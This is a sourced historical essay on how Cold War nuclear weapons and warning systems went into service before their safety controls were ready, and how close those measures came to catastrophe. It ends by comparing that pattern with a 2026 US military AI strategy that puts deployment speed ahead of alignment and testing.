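Sandia's engineers had designed safer warheads years before the armed services agreed to fit the new parts, but several missiles, radars and satellites went on duty before engineers had finished or repaired their controls. In some of these cases, governments were unwilling to wait because they feared a rival. In others, the machines were so new that they would probably have gone wrong however slowly they were built.

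### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM, fifteen months before an American one flew its full range. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a panel advising President Eisenhower warned in the Gaither Report that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. If this was true, SAC was in serious danger, because a few hundred Soviet missiles might destroy most of its bombers on the ground. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

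American intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviets would build a large force but disagreed about its size. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memo from May of that year, records their predictions from a year earlier. The CIA was already revising its figure by May, and in September a new joint estimate cut it drastically. The text of the September estimate is in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

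| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | Mid-to-late 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

The new information came mainly from the Corona spy satellites, which had begun sending back photographs in August 1960, though censors have removed this source from the published text. Analysts knew what to look for because they had learned that Soviet launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges. Many of the places they had suspected turned out to have no ICBMs. They concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller model. Air Force intelligence disagreed. The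 Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, gave the highest estimate of the Soviet force both times.

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on the problem, later wrote that the September 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four missiles, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* repeats his figure. The estimate itself was less precise, and its lower end allowed for a token salvo from a few launchers, but the United States was ahead on either count.

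It is harder to say how much the fear sped up deployment. The Bulletin article argues that it hastened the arrival of ICBMs, which leave a president only a few minutes to respond to a warning. *Are you really in a race*, a longer essay that uses the same history to warn against racing to build AI, suggests that the scare brought the American build-up forward by about five years. That figure looks high, since the American programme was already well under way. The essay's own timeline includes a failed American ICBM test in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success.

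A false belief about missile numbers hurried the build-up in the late 1950s, but officials kept building after they knew the truth. The agencies cut their estimate thirteen months before the first Minuteman went on alert, and by the end of 1967 the Air Force had 1,000 on alert. Officials had some reason to continue, because Soviet numbers did not stay low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low, because analysts underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles. The American build-up may therefore have helped create the large Soviet force it was meant to counter.

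### Minuteman's missing controls

Colonel Edward Hall and his engineers designed Minuteman to react quickly and attack in mass, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*. If ordered to launch, the officers in a control centre had to fire all ten of their missiles. In a memoir published decades later, John Rubel, a senior research official at the Pentagon, described a larger problem, which was that the controls could launch a squadron of 50 missiles only as a whole. With such controls, a single mistaken or unauthorised launch would become a large attack.

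The missiles also depended on generators that stood above ground, and once those failed, the missiles would be usable for only about six hours. A president who waited longer to retaliate would lose the chance to use them. The Kennedy administration wanted missiles that would stay usable for at least nine weeks and could be fired a few at a time. But the Air Force could not add underground generators until it built the third Minuteman base, because construction at the second was too far along.

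Rubel wrote to the Air Force about Minuteman in November 1960. McNamara pressed the matter in 1961, and the Air Force set up a committee under James Fletcher, an aerospace executive who later ran NASA. Its members came from institutions including Bell Telephone Laboratories, RAND, Harvard and the CIA. They approved the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) on 27 September, six days after the new estimate of Soviet missiles.

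The committee found that the designers had mostly satisfied the Pentagon's safety directive of June 1960, but that the directive was inadequate for such an automated weapon. It called the safety problem "sufficiently severe" to need further action. It mainly proposed a separate system that would keep every missile disabled until an enabling order arrived by a different route from the launch command, so that a fault in the launch network alone could not fire a missile. The committee also wanted constant monitoring of the decoder wheel, a critical part of the launch controls, and said that no missile should go on alert without that monitoring.

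Two other remarks in the report are relevant to whether rivalry was to blame. The committee believed the Air Force could have added all the safety features two or three years earlier, when it reviewed the original design. It also warned that several safeguards might not work while crews were first bringing the missiles into service. In December 1961 and January 1962, SAC wrote to the missile's developers about how the changes would affect its schedule.

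The committee's second warning came true at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The base accepted its first Minuteman missiles before Boeing's technicians had finished testing them, and nobody was sure they would work. Hallsell (2022), in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, writes that General Power ordered the local commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them anyway, and that Andrus's men had to "kluge the system", meaning improvise. This hurried work left launch equipment and codes together in the silo, where one person could have used them. The first missile went on alert on 27 October, or a day earlier according to Phillips. For the rest of the crisis, crews repeatedly took the missiles off alert to fix faults, then put them back on.

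Andrus was proud of the result. He said he had served in SAC long enough to believe that nobody had invented a weapon system "that professional Airmen could not outsmart". That attitude is admirable when airmen are fixing a faulty generator, but alarming when they are working around a launch safeguard. Hallsell also credits the missile's success in the crisis with helping to persuade McNamara to authorise 1,000 of them, although it had shown only that nothing went badly wrong in a few days.

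At Malmstrom, rivalry caused the shortfall almost entirely, since without a crisis the technicians would have finished their tests. Its role in the original design is less clear. The engineers could have added a second barrier with existing technology, and nothing the Soviet Union did in 1958 forced them to leave it out. But they were building the fast, massive force that SAC's war plan called for, and the safety directive for nuclear weapons came out only after they had settled the main features. A slower programme might have given the rule-makers time to catch up, but only if somebody had asked Rubel's questions.

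### Control during the Cuban missile crisis

The crisis began when an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Moscow had few ICBMs, but it had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could reach much of the United States from Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers tried to manage each move so that Khrushchev would not mistake it for the start of an attack, but they did not know about everything their own forces were doing.

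At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Air Force fitted its ICBMs with nuclear warheads when the alert began, except for one already scheduled for a test flight. At 4 a.m. on 26 October, the crew launched that missile as planned without further orders from Washington. Phillips points out that Soviet observers probably knew about the warheads but could not have known that this launch was a test. That afternoon, another test missile took off from Florida and worried American radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, until they worked out its course. The test ranges received orders to tell the radar stations about launches in advance only after this incident.

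The radar at Moorestown was part of a hurried effort to watch Cuba. Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, its operators told the national command post that a nuclear attack was under way. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. They predicted an impact 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD alerted its whole organisation and waited. Nothing exploded, and the operators explained their mistake.

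Two checks should have caught the error sooner. Other radars should have covered the same area, but they were not operating. Moorestown should also have received a routine notice that the satellite was coming, but the office that sent such notices had been given other work for the crisis.

A similar alarm came that evening. A radar at Laredo, Texas, had just begun operating when its operators mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD did not know that Laredo was operating and thought the report came from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable. Moorestown did not correct it. Again no missiles landed, and NORAD gave the warning little weight.

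New radars often produce false alarms. In the early days of long-range radar, operators mistook the rising moon for a missile attack, and no crisis was to blame. Rivalry changed who received these early mistakes. In normal times, the crews at Laredo would have learned to recognise satellites before anyone relied on their reports. The test launch at Vandenberg went ahead on schedule because nobody had thought to tell the unit to stop. It had little to do with new technology or haste, which suggests that slower deployment would not have solved every problem.

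The president also had less control over some nuclear weapons than his advisers assumed. On the night of 26 October, a U-2 spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and flew over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters set out to shoot it down, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. The American planes carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and Phillips writes that any of the pilots could have fired them at his own discretion.

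### Authority given in advance

Weapons like those on the Alaska fighters were the first that commanders could use without asking the president. In February 1955 a panel of scientists led by MIT president James Killian recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament against Soviet bombers. Such a warhead could destroy a fast, high-flying plane without a direct hit. The panel thought there would be no time to ask permission after a bomber was detected, so it also wanted "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". Eisenhower granted it on 18 April 1956, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

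Nuclear air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal in 1961. During the Cuban missile crisis, top defence officials wanted to use only conventional weapons against any bomber attack, and did not realise how much the air defence plans depended on nuclear ones.

Eisenhower took longer to give his senior commanders wider authority to use nuclear weapons in cases such as the president's death in an attack on Washington. He asked for a policy in March 1956 and approved the final instructions in late 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that he kept tightening the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". In June 1958 he objected that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out".

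The final text let commanders use nuclear weapons only in response to a major attack, and only until they could reach the president or a successor. But apart from naming missiles, it did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If the Soviet army had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own. Burr explains that Eisenhower could tolerate the risk because he trusted his commanders and did not expect Soviet leaders to start a war that would destroy them. A low chance of Soviet attack made the arrangement less dangerous, but it also weakened the case for having it.

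In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned the new president that a subordinate could "start the thermonuclear holocaust" if he faced a large Soviet military action and could not reach Kennedy.

Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In January 1963 McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

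Bombers and missiles had become so fast that an attack could arrive before anyone could reliably reach the president. This mattered only because Washington feared a surprise attack. Haste does not explain this case, since the main instructions took more than three years to write.

### The Soviet warning satellites

The Soviet Union planned its early-warning satellites, called Oko ("Eye"), in 1972. Their sensors could not pick out a rocket's flame against the Earth's surface, so the satellites looked at the edge of the planet, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. Each satellite followed an elongated orbit and could watch the American missile fields for only about six hours a day. Continuous coverage therefore required at least four satellites, and the full design called for nine.

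The early Soviet early-warning satellites were unreliable. Only seven of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way. The system began limited operations in 1978 and went on combat duty in 1982, although satellite failures and software problems continued.

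Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow that received the satellites' signals. The computer showed one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He said in the Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999) that he decided this in less than five minutes, with a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

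He gave several reasons. His training had taught him to expect a massive attack, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing. He also knew the system was "raw" and believed the authorities had rushed it into service.

The radars' silence was weak evidence, because they could not see over the horizon and would have detected real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. The small number of missiles was a better clue, but it depended on luck. If the glare that caused the alarm had looked like hundreds of missiles, Petrov's main argument would have supported a real attack. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the sensors. The program meant to filter out such reflections failed.

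Podvig's list of launches and failures implies that seven warning satellites were working at the time of the alarm, in six of the nine planned orbits. One satellite launched that April had failed in August, and another had never reached its proper orbit. After the alarm, engineers rewrote the program, and from 1984 the Soviet Union also placed warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation. These gave it a second angle on the missile fields.

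Retellings have exaggerated Petrov's role. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert on, but Petrov told the Post that it had already gone to the General Staff automatically. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, notes that he also changed several details between interviews. It quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who says the satellites were still in trial operation and had no part in launch decisions. That conflicts with the date Podvig gives for the start of combat duty and with the automatic alert. Whether or not Lata is right, the satellites were not ready. If he is right, someone had sensibly kept them out of launch decisions, and if he is wrong, the military was relying on an unfinished system.

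Petrov's word "rushed" fits the decision to rely on the system better than it fits the engineering, which took a decade. Podvig attributes the gaps in Soviet warning mainly to technical difficulties, and a programme without a rival would also have had to deal with reflections off clouds. The American satellites had early problems too. When their infrared sensors were new, operators mistook a fire at a broken gas pipeline for an enemy laser trying to blind them. Rivalry probably put the Soviet system on duty before engineers had seen a full range of seasons and sun angles. Four decades later, the satellites are still a weak point. In December 2025, the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* described the Soviet satellites' Russian successors as "not in good shape".

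### Perimeter

In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system built to ensure that its forces could retaliate even if an attack had killed the leadership. The designers considered a fully automatic version, but the one that entered service kept people in the chain, according to David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War, *The Dead Hand*. His account, based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, is less lurid than those of Western writers, who often call the system the Dead Hand and describe it as a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself.

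Soviet leaders first had to switch on the Perimeter system during a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then wait. If they lost contact with the leaders and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, the crew could launch special rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to any surviving missiles.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who expects to die in the first few minutes has a strong reason to fire as soon as a warning arrives. If he can switch on a system that will retaliate for him, he can wait to see whether the warning is true, and switch the system off if the warning is false. This resembles SAC's fail-safe rule for bombers, and it gave the Soviet Union another solution to the problem Eisenhower had solved by delegating authority.

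How much pressure Perimeter relieved depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without it. Blair believed that launching on warning had become central to their plans. If so, Perimeter may have removed a serious danger. But Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022) argues that Moscow had always meant to absorb an attack before striking back. On that view, a satellite alarm would at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command to ready the forces, and nobody would have launched before nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Perimeter would then have made an existing plan more dependable, with a smaller gain in safety.

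An accidental nuclear explosion during a communications failure could also have met two of the system's conditions at once, much as a bomber crash at Thule could have looked like a Soviet attack. This could have led to a launch only if the leaders had already switched the system on, but they were most likely to do that in a crisis, when nuclear forces move about more and accidents are more likely. The last safeguard was a few officers underground who had no way to ask anyone what had happened.

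Moscow did not tell Washington that Perimeter existed. The system could still calm Soviet leaders, but the secrecy wasted much of its value as a deterrent, since an American planner who hoped to disarm the Soviet Union by killing its leaders would not have known that the plan might fail. The Soviets certainly built Perimeter because of the rivalry, as their leaders feared accurate American missiles that could reach them within minutes. But in this case the fear produced a control system that could give them more time.

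## How close did these measures come to causing a nuclear catastrophe?

No nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Optimists credit careful leaders and working safeguards, while pessimists think luck played a large part. This disagreement affects how we should judge airborne alert, launch on warning and the other measures, because a country that got through the Cold War partly by luck should not expect the same result again.

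Chatham House (2022), a London think tank, notes that experts disagree about what counts as a near miss and whether some famous cases were close at all. One way to measure closeness is to count the safeguards that still worked. At Goldsboro in 1961, a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, nobody asked the president for a decision. By that count, the United States came much closer to an accidental explosion than to an accidental war. But the count doesn't measure how strong each remaining safeguard was, and most of the dispute is about that.

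### Luck or caution?

Scott Sagan, Bruce Blair and the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas are among the leading pessimists. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report that Pelopidas co-wrote for Chatham House, argues that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. If so, the official safeguards deserve less credit than they get.

Blair thought the danger lay in the whole system of command. In his view, both sides' communications were so fragile that neither could count on retaliating after an attack, which made each too ready to strike first in a crisis. He quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic forces as the Cold War ended, as saying that planners had structured the system "to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

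The pessimists also doubt that the record is complete. A reader commenting on *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that more secretive countries do not follow the American practice of releasing documents after 25 years. The known near misses are therefore probably an undercount, and mostly American.

Finally, they complain that organisations learn too little from the cases they know about. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, describes three failures to learn from past nuclear crises and argues that overconfidence in control is itself a danger. Sagan gives a later example in *The American Scholar*. In August 2007 the Air Force mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. Nobody had checked the missiles, because everyone assumed somebody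 else would. The plane spent more than 24 hours on runways without the special guards that nuclear weapons require.

Optimists emphasize that nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945, and that even conventional war between nuclear-armed states has been very rare (Avey, 2023). Many people in the 1940s had expected nuclear war to come quickly unless governments banned the bomb or put it under international control. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz attributed this restraint to fear, arguing that governments worry about winning or losing a conventional war but about surviving a nuclear one. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he concluded that the weapons "induce caution all around", and cited the Cuban missile crisis as an example.

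In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais tested the claim that luck prevented catastrophe against 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been prudent, and he rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant". *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso, 2021) adds that fear of losing control helped contain crises, and that frightened governments afterwards set up hotlines and improved relations.

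In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan accuses Waltz of exaggerating how much peace nuclear weapons bring. Leaders' caution also cannot prevent mechanical failures, such as a wing breaking off a bomber. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time.

Optimists reasonably reply that commanders put people in front of the screens to question what they showed, so when officers doubted the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, that was judgment and not luck. This is harder to say of people who broke the rules. Arms Control Wonk (2019) credits Petrov and others like him with a sense of common humanity, which no deterrence theory had built into the system, although Petrov's own reasons were more technical.

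Both camps could accept Tertrais's list of 49 events and still disagree. The chance of at least one catastrophe was about 39% if each event had a 1% chance of ending in one, but about 0.5% if each had a 0.01% chance. Forty-nine events without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only an average risk above about 6% per event, so they don't show which of these estimates is closer to the truth. The camps therefore have to argue about what would have happened next in each case, which is hard even when the documents are available.

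### Able Archer 83

Each autumn NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons in a headquarters exercise called Able Archer. The 1983 exercise came at a tense time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard in September, and the United States was about to place new missiles in Western Europe. In the exercise's scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes, first limited and then all-out.

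The story that Moscow mistook this for a real attack began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled a telegram of 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases, and said the KGB feared that the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun. He connected this fear with Project RYaN, an intelligence programme that looked for signs of a surprise attack, such as unusually full car parks in Washington, large blood drives, and museums closing to move their collections.

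American officials disagreed about how frightened the Soviets had been. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1989 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, reviewed the records and interviewed officials. Its report, finished in February 1990, concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", but acknowledged that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. An archive obtained the report after a twelve-year effort and published it under the title *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015).

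Part of the panel's evidence came from Leonard Perroots, an Air Force intelligence chief in Europe in 1983. He saw Soviet forces raise their alert level during the exercise and advised against raising the American level in response. The panel thought he chose correctly by instinct, since nobody had given him guidance on what such a change might mean. According to the National Security Archive, Perroots later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known then what he learned afterwards.

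Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* challenged the story in 2020 using archives from across the former Soviet bloc. It found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its organisers were arguing about which signs to include and did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986. East German and Czechoslovak officers knew the script for Able Archer and described the exercise as routine. The Soviet Politburo had held an emergency meeting about the Korean airliner, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic matters. Several Soviet generals and officials later said they had never expected an attack, and two senior figures said Able Archer had not come to their attention.

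Miles also points to the false alarm that Petrov dismissed six weeks earlier. The General Staff accepted his judgment at once, which would be odd if its officers were expecting a surprise attack.

Another of Miles's arguments is weaker. He writes that the Soviet bloc's alert ended on 9 November, exactly when the exercise moved to nuclear use, and that frightened leaders would not have relaxed then. But elsewhere he dates the exercise's nuclear phase from 7 to 11 November. Other historians have also had trouble with the basic chronology. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) reprints a letter to a journal correcting another scholar's dates for the exercise.

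Witnesses on both sides had motives to distort their accounts. Gordievsky's standing in the West depended partly on the importance of what he reported, and retired Soviet generals were reluctant to say they had panicked. The KGB's archives remain closed. Both camps in the debate have drawn on statements by Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters. He reported in 1983 that NATO was not preparing for war, but decades later he said the Soviets had been completely convinced that the exercise concealed a real strike.

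In February 2021 the State Department published a volume containing more documents. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, took them as proof that the two sides had come closer to war than historians had known. According to one document, the commander of a Soviet air army in Eastern Europe had ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The department later withdrew the volume over concerns that it revealed too much about how the United States gathers intelligence.

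Miles has the better case about the leadership, since no document from Moscow shows anyone considering a first strike. The new evidence makes the situation at lower levels of command look more dangerous. If Perroots had recommended matching the Soviet alert, each side would have seen the other getting ready, and some aircraft could have carried live bombs. Starting a war would still have taken several more mistakes. Able Archer therefore probably didn't bring the two sides to the brink of war, but the safe outcome depended partly on one officer who had no instructions for the situation.

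### What can a clean record prove?

The Cold War lasted about 45 years. If the risk of a nuclear catastrophe had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 45 years would have been about 64% (0.99^45). The fact that no catastrophe happened is therefore consistent with a risk that high.

Going 45 years without a catastrophe is evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it doesn't show that the risk was low. Statisticians commonly reject an estimate if it would have produced such a good result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, we can reject a constant risk above about 6.4% a year, such as 10%, but rejecting a constant risk of 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

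The absence of a catastrophe is still weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone in 1946 thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After 45 years without a catastrophe, that person should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 60%.

The actual risk varied over time. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, allows that this may have been too pessimistic. Kennedy was also speaking of war, which might not have become nuclear. But if he was right and a war would have become nuclear, that crisis alone was as dangerous as an annual risk of roughly 0.9% to 1.5% throughout the Cold War.

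### What do the published estimates show?

Since the record allows such a wide range, researchers have tried to build estimates from smaller parts. The most detailed estimate of inadvertent nuclear war is in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a disaster. In the simplest branch, a false alarm occurs, officers take it seriously enough to bring in the president, and the president orders a launch before discovering the mistake. The yearly risk from that branch is the number of false alarms a year multiplied by the probability of each later step.

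For the first step, they used American records of false alarms from 1977 to 1983. They had almost no data for the last step, because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm. They knew of only one false alarm that had led a president to consider launching. In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine missile. Their formula for events that have never happened starts by treating every probability as equally likely. With only one case and no launch, it gives an average chance of one in three that a president would launch the next time. Few people who have studied presidents would put the chance that high, but one case is too little evidence to rule it out.

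The team ran the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible inputs. The median result was a 0.9% yearly risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If the risk stayed constant for 45 years, the low end of that range would give less than a 1% chance of war, and the high end about 96%. When the team assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3%.

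This model assumes that the two countries are in crisis less than 0.2% of the time, yet crises account for about half of the total risk in its main version.

Martin Hellman, an engineer who has proposed assessing nuclear deterrence with the risk methods used for nuclear power plants, put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year. He acknowledges that the methods fit power plants better, because a cooling pump either works or fails, whereas an analyst has to judge how dangerous a crisis is. A survey described by Harvard's Belfer Center instead asked people how likely it is that a nuclear catastrophe will kill at least 10 million people by 2045.

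| Estimate | Method | Risk covered | Approximate yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, main version | Fault tree | US–Russian war from a false alarm | 0.9% (range 0.02–7%) |
| Barrett and colleagues, crises only | Fault tree | Same, but only during a crisis | 0.3% (range 0.001–5%) |
| Hellman | Analysis of past crises | US–Russian nuclear war from any cause | 1% |
| Nuclear experts | Survey | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.25% (5% in total) |
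| Forecasters with strong records | Survey | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.05% (1% in total) |

The survey's yearly figures come from spreading its totals evenly over about two decades. The different estimates should not be averaged, because they cover different dangers and periods, and the survey concerns the future. Barrett and colleagues warn that some of their inputs are probably too high, but also that their model leaves out many ways a war could start. Scouras concludes that no single method is good enough and that analysts should combine what they can learn from each. According to RAND, the United States does not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

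The fault tree is more useful for comparing policies than for finding the true level of risk. If both countries lowered their alert levels half the time, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to about 0.5%. This drop follows almost directly from the assumption that forces on lower alert would not launch in response to a false alarm. The model covers only launches ordered before an attack arrives, so the risk it measures would disappear if both countries gave up that option.

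### How many attacks did the measures deter?

To justify a yearly risk of 0.9%, launch on warning would have had to reduce the yearly risk of a deliberate attack by at least 0.9 percentage points, assuming equal damage. If the true yearly risk was 0.02%, a reduction of 0.02 points would have been enough. Nobody can measure the reduction, because the absence of an attack looks the same whether deterrence prevented one or nobody wanted to attack. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* notes that historians still disagree about what caused the First World War, despite millions of pages of documents, and concludes that we do not really know why no thermonuclear war has happened.

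Deterrence is one explanation for why leaders did not use nuclear weapons during the Cold War. A rival explanation, which Defense Priorities points to, is a taboo against using them. Such a taboo would make leaders reluctant to use them even where retaliation seemed unlikely, and it would not have depended on keeping bombers in the air.

Ending some of these measures was the nearest thing to an experiment on whether they were needed to prevent a Soviet attack. The United States stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert in 1968, and President George H. W. Bush took the remaining bombers off ground alert in September 1991. The Soviet Union did not attack after either change, and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, soon responded to the second with similar steps.

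The absence of an attack after airborne alert ended in 1968 is weak evidence that the alert was unnecessary, for the same reason that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If airborne alert had been cutting the yearly risk of attack from 0.2% to 0.1%, ending it would have lowered the chance of 23 years without an attack, from 1968 to 1991, only from about 98% to 95.5%. Those years do rule out that airborne alert was preventing an otherwise likely attack, since a yearly risk above about 12% would probably have led to one by 1991, but they are little help in judging whether it had a small benefit.

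By 1968 submarines and hardened silos had made the airborne bombers less important, and by late 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up. The results therefore cannot show that airborne alert was useless in 1958, but they are consistent with its having become unnecessary by the time it ended.

Soviet records offer another kind of indirect evidence. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, privately told his East German counterpart that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. As Soviet leader two years later, he told an American visitor that war might come through miscalculation. Miles found Soviet-bloc officials worrying about falling behind the West and losing their ability to retaliate, not looking for a chance to strike. The measures may have deterred very little because these officials were never tempted to attack, or deterrence may be the reason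 they were not tempted. Conversations from the 1980s also cannot show what an earlier Soviet leader would have done in 1958 if he had found American bombers defenceless on the ground.

Even Waltz's argument gives limited support to these measures. He believed that nuclear weapons had kept the peace, but he also wrote that the United States had far more warheads than deterrence required. A government can accept his explanation and still conclude that it could have kept its bombs on the ground and waited to confirm an attack before retaliating.

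Measures that the enemy did not know about, such as Perimeter and the details of American delegated launch authority, are the least likely to have deterred anyone. Old electrical switches in American bombs did not deter the Soviet Union, so the United States could have replaced them sooner with little loss of deterrence, as long as enough other weapons stayed ready during the work.

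## Does rushing AI into service for national security repeat the pattern?

In October 1962 the Strategic Air Command put Minuteman missiles on alert before technicians had finished testing them, because a Soviet attack seemed the greater danger. In January 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted a similar ranking of risks as its general policy for artificial intelligence.

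### The Department of War's strategy

In the memo that set out the policy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). His commanders therefore had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define "imperfect alignment", but in AI the phrase normally refers to misalignment, so he seems to have been willing to accept some unintended behaviour in exchange for speed.

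His reasons were mostly about learning. Commercial models improve so quickly that a department with slow procurement would always be using old ones. He also wanted to build on American advantages that rivals would struggle to copy, such as private investment, computing power and two decades of operational data. He expected the side that put systems in operators' hands, collected feedback within days and updated fastest to stay ahead. On this view, early failures are useful because they show engineers what to fix.

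His main orders follow from this:

- The newest commercial models should reach users within 30 days of their public release, and suppliers' ability to do this becomes a primary criterion for buying models.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers".
- Officials should approach trade-offs involving risk as if the country were at war.
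- Within 180 days, new AI contracts must allow "any lawful use" of the models.
- Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" must each give a first demonstration within six months. One develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's three million staff.

According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. The Navy has since approved its own strategy, which also accepts imperfect alignment to avoid slow adoption. The Navy plans an "AI War Council" that would pre-approve wartime changes to the rules on data sharing and deployment. Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders also gave approval in advance, but for the use of nuclear weapons, which are far more dangerous.

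AI can save a lot of time. A Navy program reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Even if officers then spent eight hours checking the result, the job would take only about a twentieth of the original time, so it is odd to class testing as an obstacle.

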